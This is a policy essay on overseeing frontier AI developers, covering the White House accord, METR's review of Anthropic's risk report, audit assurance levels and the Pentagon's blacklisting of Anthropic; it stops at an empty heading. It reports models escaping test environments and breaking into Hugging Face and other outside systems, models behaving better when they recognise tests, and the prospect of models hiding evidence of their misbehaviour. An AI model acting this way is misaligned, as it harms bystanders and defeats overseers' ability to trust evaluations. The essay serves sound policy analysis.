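# Holding AI companies to account without handing control of AI to governments

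## Why company self-oversight and government control both cause worry

Frontier models are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and only a few companies can afford to train them. The best-known in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Each decides largely for itself whether its newest system is safe enough to use and sell. Two fears drive the debate over who else should have a say. Companies left alone may take risks with other people's safety, and a government strong enough to stop them may misuse that power. Many proposals therefore call for checkers whom neither the company nor whoever is in office fully controls.

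### What a developer decides alone

A developer chooses which dangers to test a model for, how thoroughly to test, and how much of the results to publish. It also chooses when its own staff may start using the model (internal use), which can happen long before the public hears of it, and when to make the model available to outsiders (deployment).

Outsiders play some part in overseeing AI companies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department office that tests AI models, has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) points out that these are voluntary. Private testers depend on contracts that the public rarely sees, and developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of their work, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and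 colleagues, 2026). When Anthropic held back its Mythos model in 2026 because of cybersecurity risks, many people thought the decision responsible, but Hatheway concluded that public safety had come to depend on which chief executive was in charge. Laws in California, New York and Illinois limit companies' discretion to some extent, and the European Union's AI Act limits it further.

The White House has so far preferred to leave the decisions to the companies. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers: internal controls on each model, an internal team that tests those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives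 the reports and makes sure problems are fixed. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force and gives the government no new power to fine a company or block a model, as Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is ‘Morally Binding’, Urges Tech Giants To ‘Self-Police’* explains. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, treated the job as done, according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

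### The case for outside accountability

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into computer systems, and had lowered some of their guardrails to do so. The models exploited a flaw in another vendor's software, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Metz reports in *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test* that they were looking for secret information that would help them with the test. Economists call a cost that falls on a bystander an externality, and a company that counts only its own losses will spend too little on preventing it. One of the models in the test had not been released, so a safety rule that applied only from release would not have covered it.

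The bystander also knows less than the developer. When Hugging Face reported the intrusion on July 16, it had worked out that an autonomous AI agent was responsible, but it could only guess whose until OpenAI supplied the answer on July 21. Its cofounder Clement Delangue wrote that the company had suspected a frontier lab (Gokmen, 2026, *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing, carried out cyberattack*). Few victims would have got as far as Hugging Face did. Wider publication would help, but only up to a point. Brundage and colleagues argue that many safety details are rightly confidential and take an expert to interpret, so they want auditors with access to non-public material.

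Competition makes matters worse because it rewards speed. Months before the break-in, two OpenAI employees emailed executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time, according to *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* in The New York Times, which saw the messages. OpenAI replied that it takes such concerns seriously and has slowed some development.

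Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and a critic of its safety record, called this "in some sense" an OpenAI-specific problem but added that the other companies were not much better. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped test environments and attacked outside systems. These disclosures make it more plausible that the cause is companies' incentives rather than one company's carelessness. The people who must judge whether a model is too risky work for a company that wants to release it before its rivals do.

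### The case against government control

None of this settles who should check AI companies. The government is the obvious candidate, but the objections to it grow as it gets more power. Control here means the power to decide which models a company may build, use or sell.

Officials who can withhold approval for an AI model can do so for bad reasons. If a developer's chief executive criticises a policy, officials could delay the company's next model for months without admitting why, because the technical questions are hard enough to justify almost any delay. This fear became more concrete when the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, which has fought the decision in court. Legislators also worry about informal pressure. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) describes a bipartisan draft bill, released by two members of Congress in June 2026, that would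 order a study of "jawboning", in which officials informally press companies to do things the officials could not lawfully command.

Officials can also use the same discretion to help their friends. A company racing its competitors gains a great deal from a quick approval or a seat on the committee that drafts the rules. In May 2026 the White House was considering a working group of officials and industry executives to design a federal review of new models. Hatheway objected that companies facing a review should not help to design it.

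Even an honest agency can end up serving the firms it oversees, a problem known as regulatory capture. In his classic 1971 account, the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation and shape it to their own benefit. Capture happens mostly because a rule may be worth billions to a handful of firms but only a few dollars to any one citizen, so the firms have far more reason to take part in rulemaking. With AI, agencies may also lack the expertise to judge what companies tell them. By Hatheway's figures, nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, and private owners hold nearly 80 percent of the world's AI computing power. An agency without its own experts and machines has to rely on the companies to understand the technology. Even a strict-looking rule can be a product of capture. For example, an expensive approval procedure would protect large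 developers if newcomers could not afford it.

Another worry is that a government might use the technology for surveillance. An agency that reviews a model before release gets early access to it, and one option before the White House in May was to have intelligence officials, including the National Security Agency, do the review. Such an agency could use its access to find and close security holes, but it could also use a capable model to read more of citizens' communications than any staff of human analysts could. The fear is about what could happen, and it has some force because a shortage of staff has always been one of the practical limits on surveillance.

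A single authority can also be wrong. If it misses a danger, no other body is there to catch the mistake, and if an election replaces its leaders, the new ones may drop its standards. The Trump administration spent its first year dismantling safety frameworks from the Biden years, which would have left anyone relying on those alone with little protection.

These objections are stronger against some government powers than others. An agency that can only demand test results has far fewer ways to punish a critic than one that can keep a product off the market.

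### What Americans want

Americans worry about both company self-oversight and government control. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports that 76 percent of 2,980 people surveyed in October 2026 thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, including 86 percent of Democrats and 68 percent of Republicans. Among daily users of AI, 73 percent thought so. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that, in response to a different question the same month, 66 percent wanted more regulation and 12 percent wanted less. Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* reports on an AP-NORC poll in which about eight in ten adults thought it very or extremely important that the government keep AI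 under human control.

Public confidence is low in both tech companies and the government. Only 33 percent of adults had confidence in tech leaders in November, fewer than for any other group in Pew Research Center's *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (2026). In February, 67 percent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59 percent had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026).

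In 2024, under a Democratic president, 70 percent of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats doubted the government's ability to regulate AI. Under a Republican president, those figures shifted to 61 percent of Republicans and 74 percent of Democrats. People seem to judge the regulator partly by who runs it, which is a reason to design one that their opponents could run without doing much harm.

Navigator Research also asked people to pick the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI. Independent experts outside government and industry came first with 48 percent, ahead of a new federal agency with 33 percent and AI companies with 21 percent. This is encouraging for a middle course between company and government control, but "independent experts" is a flattering label, and it leaves open who would appoint and pay them.

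### Two positions that reject the middle course

One camp thinks that markets and courts already hold AI companies to account. A developer whose model attacks strangers loses customers, frightens investors and invites lawsuits, and the ordinary law of negligence, fraud and consumer protection applies to AI companies as it does to any others. On this view, new rules would cost small firms the most, weakening the competition that might restrain large ones, and could slow the United States in its race with China. The science of assessing AI models is also young. Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* reports that Sacks has dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". The word is harsh, but the concern behind it is fair. A legal duty to pass a test that measures the wrong thing would give false comfort, and legislatures are slow to repeal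 such duties.

Market discipline, however, needs buyers who can tell a careful developer from a careless one. Brundage and colleagues argue that buyers can't do this without credible audits, because a careless developer can make similar safety claims at lower cost. Courts mostly act after the damage is done, and no company could pay for a disaster with mass casualties. Much of the disagreement is about how bad the worst plausible accident is, and whether smaller accidents will happen first, early enough for everyone to learn from them. Both sides can cite the Hugging Face break-in. The damage was limited and OpenAI admitted its role within a week, but the victim depended on that admission.

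The opposite camp thinks private auditors are too weak. Anthropic's leaked prospectus sketches a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, Basu reports, and an auditor cannot force a company of that size to open its records, or halt its work if it refuses. A state can do both, and it has a mandate because voters can remove its government but not a company's chief executive. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed to stop building AI infrastructure until the government can require reviews of AI products, and to give the public 50 percent ownership of the largest AI companies through a sovereign wealth fund, according to Cervantes in *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*. Sanders objects that a few "Big Tech oligarchs" are deciding the technology's future "with no democratic input".

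In response to the fear of retaliation, people in this camp argue that officials who want to hurt a company can already use contracts, taxes and prosecutions, so doing without a strong safety regulator gives little protection and leaves the public exposed. That is a good argument for a regulator but a weaker one for government ownership, because a government that owns half of a company profits from the growth it is supposed to restrain. Supporters also cannot choose which future administration will hold the shares. This camp and supporters of the middle course disagree about whether law can constrain such an authority enough, through fixed grounds for its decisions and a right of appeal.

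### Six instruments that share the name of oversight

People use "oversight" to mean very different things, which an example can help separate. Suppose a developer has a safety framework, meaning its own written rules for assessing and limiting severe risks. One rule forbids releasing a model until it refuses at least 99 percent of requests for help breaking into a hospital's computers.

With disclosure, the developer publishes the rule and its own score, say 99.2 percent, so the public knows what the company claims. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. For example, testers send the model a thousand requests that it should refuse under the rule and count 992 refusals. A compliance audit is an outside check of whether the developer followed its framework. The auditor checks whether the developer tested the version it released or an earlier one, and whether the developer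 waited for the result before releasing it. To do this, the auditor reads logs and interviews staff, and may never use the model.

If the company passes, an adequacy assessment then evaluates whether the rule itself was good enough. A rule of refusing 99 percent of requests may not be, because an attacker can rephrase and try again. If each attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. The developer has followed its own rule, but the hospital is still exposed. Brundage and colleagues use "audit" both for checking a company's claims and for judging its practices against outside standards, so news that a developer "passed an audit" can mean either.

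Licensing makes the act illegal without prior permission. In the example, the developer could not release the model until an official had accepted the hospital test. The licence can be required for the developer, as with a bank, or for the model, as with a new drug. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would be required for the verifier, a private body that assesses developers. Under liability, the developer can release the model without permission, but if a break-in shuts the hospital down, the hospital sues and a court decides whether the developer must pay. The prospect of paying can make a developer careful, but only if victims can prove whose model caused the damage and the developer has the money.

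### Five questions to put to any design

1. Who sets the standard? If the developer writes it, a flawless compliance audit may only certify a weak rule.
2. Who chooses and pays the checker? A checker who hopes for next year's contract has a reason to go easy. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties, and would create an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke their accreditation. Support in kind counts too: METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, receives computing credits from the labs it works with, Hatheway notes.
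3. What may the checker see? Someone who can test only the public product learns nothing about a model in internal use, or about a warning that executives set aside.
4. Who can stop a model, and for how long? A thirty-day hold and an indefinite ban are different powers, and either may cover internal use or only release.
5. Who can overrule that decision? A developer needs somewhere to appeal against a vindictive stop, and the public needs somewhere to challenge a lax approval.

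Under the White House accord, the companies will set standards among themselves at regular meetings. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) observes that the accord leaves open who will choose the external auditors and what standards those auditors will apply. A critical report goes to a committee of the company's own board, and if the committee lets the model run, the accord gives nobody outside the company the power to reverse that decision.

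## METR's review of Anthropic's risk report: what an outside check can establish

Even before Anthropic signed the White House accord, it let METR, the nonprofit that tests frontier models, publish reviews of its arguments about risk. In the October 20, 2026 review, METR's researchers thought Anthropic was probably right that its models posed little risk of catastrophe, but they did not think it had shown this.

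### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic published its second risk report in August 2026, covering February to July. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, as "low". Its previous rating was "very low", according to a security blogger's reading of the 186-page document, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

The rating rests on eight linked claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which apply mainly to Mythos 5 and to a model that Anthropic calls only "Model 2". Anthropic first argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the skills needed to do serious harm without anyone noticing. It also expects little harm from the misalignment it already knows about. As for misalignment it has missed, Anthropic considers severe pervasive misalignment, which would affect a model's behaviour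 almost everywhere, very unlikely. It expects little harm from context-dependent misalignment, which would appear only in certain situations.

Anthropic thinks safeguards such as monitoring would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model's misalignment were known or context-dependent. It rates success as only "somewhat likely" if the misalignment were pervasive and undetected. It also argues that it has considered the right dangers, and that there is little risk of somebody deliberately building misalignment into a model.

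Anthropic gives four reasons for its claim that severe pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", and it words each more cautiously than the claim. For example, it says that experience with earlier models makes such misalignment "unlikely", and that what it knows about its training processes makes it "somewhat unlikely". Several modest reasons can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't all fail for the same cause, and these might. If current models behave well whenever they recognise a test, their test results would be misleading, and if earlier models did the same, so would Anthropic's experience with them. Anthropic lists this possibility among the limitations of its argument. It also warns that models may have more covert ability than it believes, that abilities could change suddenly with scale, and that context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than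 expected.

### What METR saw and who could cut it

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes METR's review as "relatively lightweight". The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included material missing from the public one. They could judge whether the argument was coherent, but could not independently check the facts Anthropic based it on.

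Anthropic could have removed any passage or vetoed the whole review, but did neither. After hearing from the company, the reviewers made small edits, mostly to wording and clarity, and changed none of their conclusions.

METR had more access a year earlier, when it wrote its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic supplied internal documents and written answers, and METR interviewed staff. Sam Bowman of Anthropic recalled in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that METR could ask many parts of the company for information directly. Anthropic was not obliged to maintain that access, and METR based its October 2026 review on a single document even though the models had become far more capable.

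### How the risk can be low and the argument weak

METR's best guess was that Anthropic had the level of risk right. But the reviewers thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or its success in training models to behave. Jurkovic and colleagues judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also were not confident that the methods behind the assessment would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one.

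The two judgments fit together because a catastrophe of this kind needs several things to go wrong at once. In a simplified form:

risk = (chance that the model is dangerously misaligned) × (chance that it is capable enough to cause a catastrophe) × (chance that the safeguards fail)

If any one factor is close to zero, so is the product, however little anyone knows about the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nobody can get the chance of dangerous misalignment below 30 percent, and that the safeguards have a 50 percent chance of failing. If there is a 1 percent chance that the model is capable enough, the risk is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.15 percent. If a later model has a 50 percent chance of being capable enough, the risk rises to 7.5 percent, even though the alignment training and the safeguards are no worse.

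An argument that depends on a model's lack of ability will therefore stop holding at some point, and it is hard to tell how soon. METR returned to the question of ability in November in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the part of Anthropic's report about models that speed up AI research. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. It also thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

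The material that Anthropic withheld from the public mattered most for the third factor, the safeguards. The reviewers read examples that appear only in the internal version and came to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their verdict stood because it did not depend much on monitoring, but the finding weakens Anthropic's claim that its safeguards would probably catch what its tests had missed. A careful outsider with only the public report would have overestimated the monitoring and had no way to discover the error.

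METR had objected to Anthropic's reasoning before. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (METR, May 2026) assessed Anthropic's earlier argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy had become too easy for its models, so the company relied on a survey of 16 employees. METR thought the survey showed little, partly because it was small and partly because people are bad at answering such questions accurately. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence, including METR's own tests of the model and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research. On Anthropic's evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion.

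In 2025, by Bowman's account, METR disputed some details but agreed that Anthropic had *shown* the risk to be very low. The reviews cover different risks, so they are only roughly comparable. Still, they suggest that evidence that was good enough for weaker models is becoming insufficient for stronger ones.

### A published criticism, on the company's terms

Anthropic had the power to stop METR's unflattering review but allowed it, and the reviewers were willing to write it even though they depended on the company for access. Sceptics of voluntary oversight should concede that this is evidence that a company will sometimes tolerate criticism.

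METR's review is much weaker evidence that voluntary oversight works in general. When a company can veto publication, the public sees only the reviews it allowed and can't tell from them how many it blocked. Anthropic also chose METR and decided what METR would read. A company with more to hide could have chosen a more lenient reviewer, shared less material or invited no one. Just before Anthropic announced better terms, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared the findings might reveal trade secrets.

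According to Bowman, METR has no financial relationship with Anthropic, so it lacks the most obvious conflict of interest. It does receive computing credits from the labs, but these are a much weaker tie than the fees an ordinary auditor receives from a client, which have caused trouble in other industries. The need for access creates more pressure, because a company may refuse further access to an evaluator that embarrasses it too badly, and evaluators can do little work on frontier models without access.

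Anthropic improved METR's terms five days before the review came out, too late for them to apply to it. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that a METR team would get access much like an employee's, and wrote that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess. Reuters reported the details in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the access that Anthropic's own risk assessors have, but not customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices. It kept the right to make narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what they cover.

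Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic plans three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest will do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons, started in that tier. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access after the review, so the company decides which evaluators get access and whether to expand it later.

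On November 5, METR published its first assessment under high access, a study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the missing details could help competitors. It may well be right, since facts about how a company trains its models quickly are useful both to rivals and to anyone estimating the danger. METR was able to publish a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know how much is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgment to accept its conclusions.

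Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that this kind of trust should be kept to a minimum and that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Other companies could then copy methods that work, and outside scientists, who stand to gain much less from faster development than company employees do, could join the debate about standards. Publication would also expose bad evaluators, because people who see only a verdict can't tell whether the investigation was thorough or lenient.

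### What a full audit would involve

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes stronger outside scrutiny. It works on standards and methods for auditors but does not audit companies itself. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal introduced earlier, Brundage and colleagues define such auditing as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, together with evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards. Both would require deep and secure access to non-public information.

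Current practice falls short by that measure. Brundage and colleagues argue that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. Outside testers often examine one model at a time, but many of the risks arise from how the company handles the model. The version that customers use may be much safer than the one that staff use, and good test results don't help if thieves can copy the model. The proposal therefore covers the whole company, including its security, its internal use of models and how it makes decisions.

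Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which differ in how much the auditor sees, how long the audit lasts and how much confidence the result deserves.

**Level 1** is roughly the best outside testing that companies arrange today. Auditors examine particular systems for a limited time, with limited access to non-public information, and take much of what the company provides on trust. They can find mistakes and exaggerated claims, but can give little assurance that the company has left nothing out.

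At **Level 2**, auditors examine the organisation as well as particular systems. They stay longer and see more internal material, so they can compare what the company has told them with its records and what its staff say. Their findings deserve more confidence, though they still assume that the company broadly cooperates. Brundage and colleagues suggest Level 1 as a baseline for frontier developers and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them.

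**Level 3** calls for deeper access over a longer engagement. Auditors should rely on evidence they have checked themselves rather than on the company's summaries, so that they can be highly confident even on matters where the company has a motive to mislead them.

**Level 4** is continuous verification that would work even if a company were determined to deceive its auditors. It is meant to be strong enough for governments to rely on in an international treaty, where each side expects the other to cheat if it can. The methods for this are not yet fully developed.

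METR's October review belongs at the bottom of this scale, or arguably just below it. The reviewers saw non-public information, but they tested no model and inspected no records for the review, and Anthropic could have suppressed the result. They also had no agreed standard for judging the company. Their review was closest to an adequacy assessment, since they asked whether Anthropic's reasons supported its rating, not whether staff had followed the company's rules.

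METR's work since mid-October looks more like Level 2. Six people with internal access can check a doubtful statement against the systems it describes. But they still cannot see the design of the models, and Anthropic could presumably end the arrangement, so calling it a complete Level 2 audit would be an overstatement.

Cotra doubts that outside investigators should aim to "audit" AI companies yet. An auditor needs a claim precise enough to be true or false, and Cotra thinks companies' statements about losing control of AI are too vague for that. No company's public claims cover all the important questions, either. Outside investigators would then do more good by forming hypotheses about what might go wrong and looking for evidence, as scientists do, than by checking the items on a company's list. The disagreement with Brundage and colleagues is partly about timing, because Cotra also wants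 shared technical standards and uniform enforcement eventually. But if the standards are not ready, a certificate that a company meets them is worth little, however deep the auditor's access.

### Auditors on the company's own payroll

A company can do some of this work itself through an internal audit team, which checks other teams' work and usually reports to the board so that the managers it criticises cannot suppress its findings. The second layer of the White House accord is a similar internal team that tests the company's controls.

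Anthropic has had a version of this. For its 2025 report, Bowman said, a separate alignment stress-testing team had all the same information as the people making the case. The team checked the facts, did its own analysis and wrote a critique in which it disputed some of the framing but agreed with the conclusion. The August 2026 report also contains a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model. Claude's review may catch errors of logic, but it is poor evidence about misalignment, because a misaligned model could be expected to write a reassuring review.

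Internal auditors work at the company all year and can see secrets it would never show an outsider. But they share an employer, and often assumptions, with the people they check. Internal scrutiny can also miss problems for a long time. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* discloses that one of the company's classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous requests, had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months.

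### Why better access does not solve everything

Deeper access helps only if there is something reliable to measure, and models increasingly recognise when somebody is testing them. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. OpenAI faces the same problem as Anthropic. Its *How we measure alignment* (December 3, 2026) treats test awareness as part of the question of whether results carry over to real use. OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of test awareness than its predecessor, according to OpenAI's own safety documentation, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Mowshowitz adds that the predecessor was already highly aware, sometimes without showing it.

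A model that behaves differently under test will mislead an honest, independent auditor as easily as it misleads its developer. The usual remedy is to also examine what models do in ordinary work, which requires access to the company's internal logs. Even this may stop working if AI systems start covering up evidence of their own misbehaviour, which METR warned in October could happen.

Methods also become outdated within months. Once a model gets nearly everything right on a test, the test can no longer show whether the next model is more dangerous. This had happened to Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research by August, and earlier in the year Anthropic had fallen back on the survey of 16 people. The review itself was also soon out of date, because METR's verdict on Anthropic's July models appeared in late October, when METR had already tested a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.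 Anyone who wanted to know whether Anthropic's current models were safe had to assume that little had changed over the summer.

A shortage of people also limits outside review. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Krell welcomed the arrangement but thought the team would spend most of its time keeping up with the company's documents. Anthropic had compared its evaluators to bank examiners, and Krell pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. Money is probably not the tightest constraint, at least for METR, which announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. People who understand frontier models well enough to challenge the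 companies that make them are harder to find, and those companies also want to hire them.

Every outsider with deep access is also another target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, attackers probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes no sensitive information was reached in either. Auditors who held a developer's secrets would need security close to the developer's own, which would raise costs and make it harder for small organisations to do the work.

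### Partial checks still find errors

Despite these limits, outside review has found flaws that the companies' own staff had missed. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In October, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had done the same at OpenAI over a short period, with a similar result.

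Some of the errors were mundane. In its review of the 16-person survey, METR noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no", a mistake that took only a second reader to catch. It made thin evidence look slightly stronger, but did not determine whether the models were dangerous.

These successes support a narrower use of outside checks than the word "audit" suggests. A reviewer who finds a hole in a monitoring system has proved that it exists, but finding none in three weeks proves very little, because a longer search might find some. A brief check can therefore be an inexpensive way to improve a company's safety and still be a bad basis for telling the public that the company is safe. This matters more when a law makes the check compulsory, since companies will want a pass to count as clearance.

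Even the prospect of a check can be useful. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and reported three incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) recounts that in August, while gathering files to share with METR, staff came across transcripts the search had missed and found a fourth break-in, which had gone unnoticed since January. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

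## The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic: government power used against a developer

The Pentagon, unlike METR, had powers that Anthropic had not given it, and in early 2026 it used them to blacklist the company after a contract dispute. One federal court has ruled that the blacklisting was illegal retaliation, while another has upheld part of it.

### The contract and its two exceptions

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's main model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The terms for the military were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. But they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets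 without a human decision.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out this history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She found no sign that the Pentagon had at first seen the two limits as a security risk. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons by itself, and that AI made kinds of surveillance possible that lawmakers had not foreseen. For instance, an agency might buy location and spending records, which can be lawful, and have a model turn them into a profile of every adult in a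 city.

The argument became public in January 2026, when Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon AI contract allow "any lawful use" and Amodei published an essay calling for firm limits on how democracies use AI. The two men met on February 24. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, Hegseth would declare it a supply-chain risk. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats were inconsistent because they implied that Claude was both too dangerous to use and too valuable to give up.

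Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the changeover. Just over an hour later Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and forbade military contractors from doing any business with it. Taken literally, this meant that a firm that built engines for the navy could no longer use Claude to write its advertisements. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for ‘arrogance,’ and that’s illegal* (Huamani, 2026).

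### Two laws with different targets

Hegseth formalized the designation on March 3 under two laws. The older, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, lets the Secretary keep a supplier out of national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or for commanding troops. Congress passed the law because it feared that a global supply chain left military computers open to attack. The law covers only the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" such a system. The Secretary must first consult procurement officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and tell Congress which alternatives the Pentagon considered.

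The other law is 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, it covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, extract data from it or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. An agency can exclude the supplier, and if the need is urgent, it can do so before the supplier can respond. Hegseth declared the need urgent. The Pentagon then told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

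Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. It challenged the § 4713 designation in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, because the 2018 act assigns such challenges to that court, as Hickey explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (2026). Officials had rarely used either law. Lawfare identified only one earlier public case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* describes Anthropic as the first American company to receive the label.

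### Judge Lin finds unlawful retaliation

Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, the company had to show that its speech was constitutionally protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still have won by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

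The officials' own words were the best evidence of motive. Hegseth's announcement accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal". The only risk analysis behind the § 3252 designation was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Anthropic. Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because the company was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Yet on March 4, the day after the designation, he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. By April, other officials were discussing how to use Anthropic's new Mythos model. Lin concluded that the administration wanted to make a public example of a critic and did not really fear sabotage.

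The government's lawyers replied that refusing the contract terms would have led to the same result even if Anthropic had kept quiet. Lin was not persuaded, because the Pentagon had worked under the same restrictions for two years without raising a security concern until the dispute became public.

The government's technical case was also weak. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it cannot see, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government offered nothing to contradict this. Its lawyers then argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to install it, and that many other software suppliers could do the same kind of harm.

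Lin also found that the government violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process by penalizing Anthropic without notice or a chance to reply. A hearing could have made a difference, since the company would have corrected the mistake about remote control. Hegseth had not followed the procedure in § 3252 either. He discussed no specific alternative to a designation, and he relied on Michael's assessment although the Pentagon's rules required an assessment from the under secretary for intelligence.

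The ruling blocked Trump's government-wide ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the § 3252 designation. It did not require the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic, and Lin rejected the company's separate claim that Trump had exceeded the president's constitutional powers.

### The D.C. Circuit upholds the other designation

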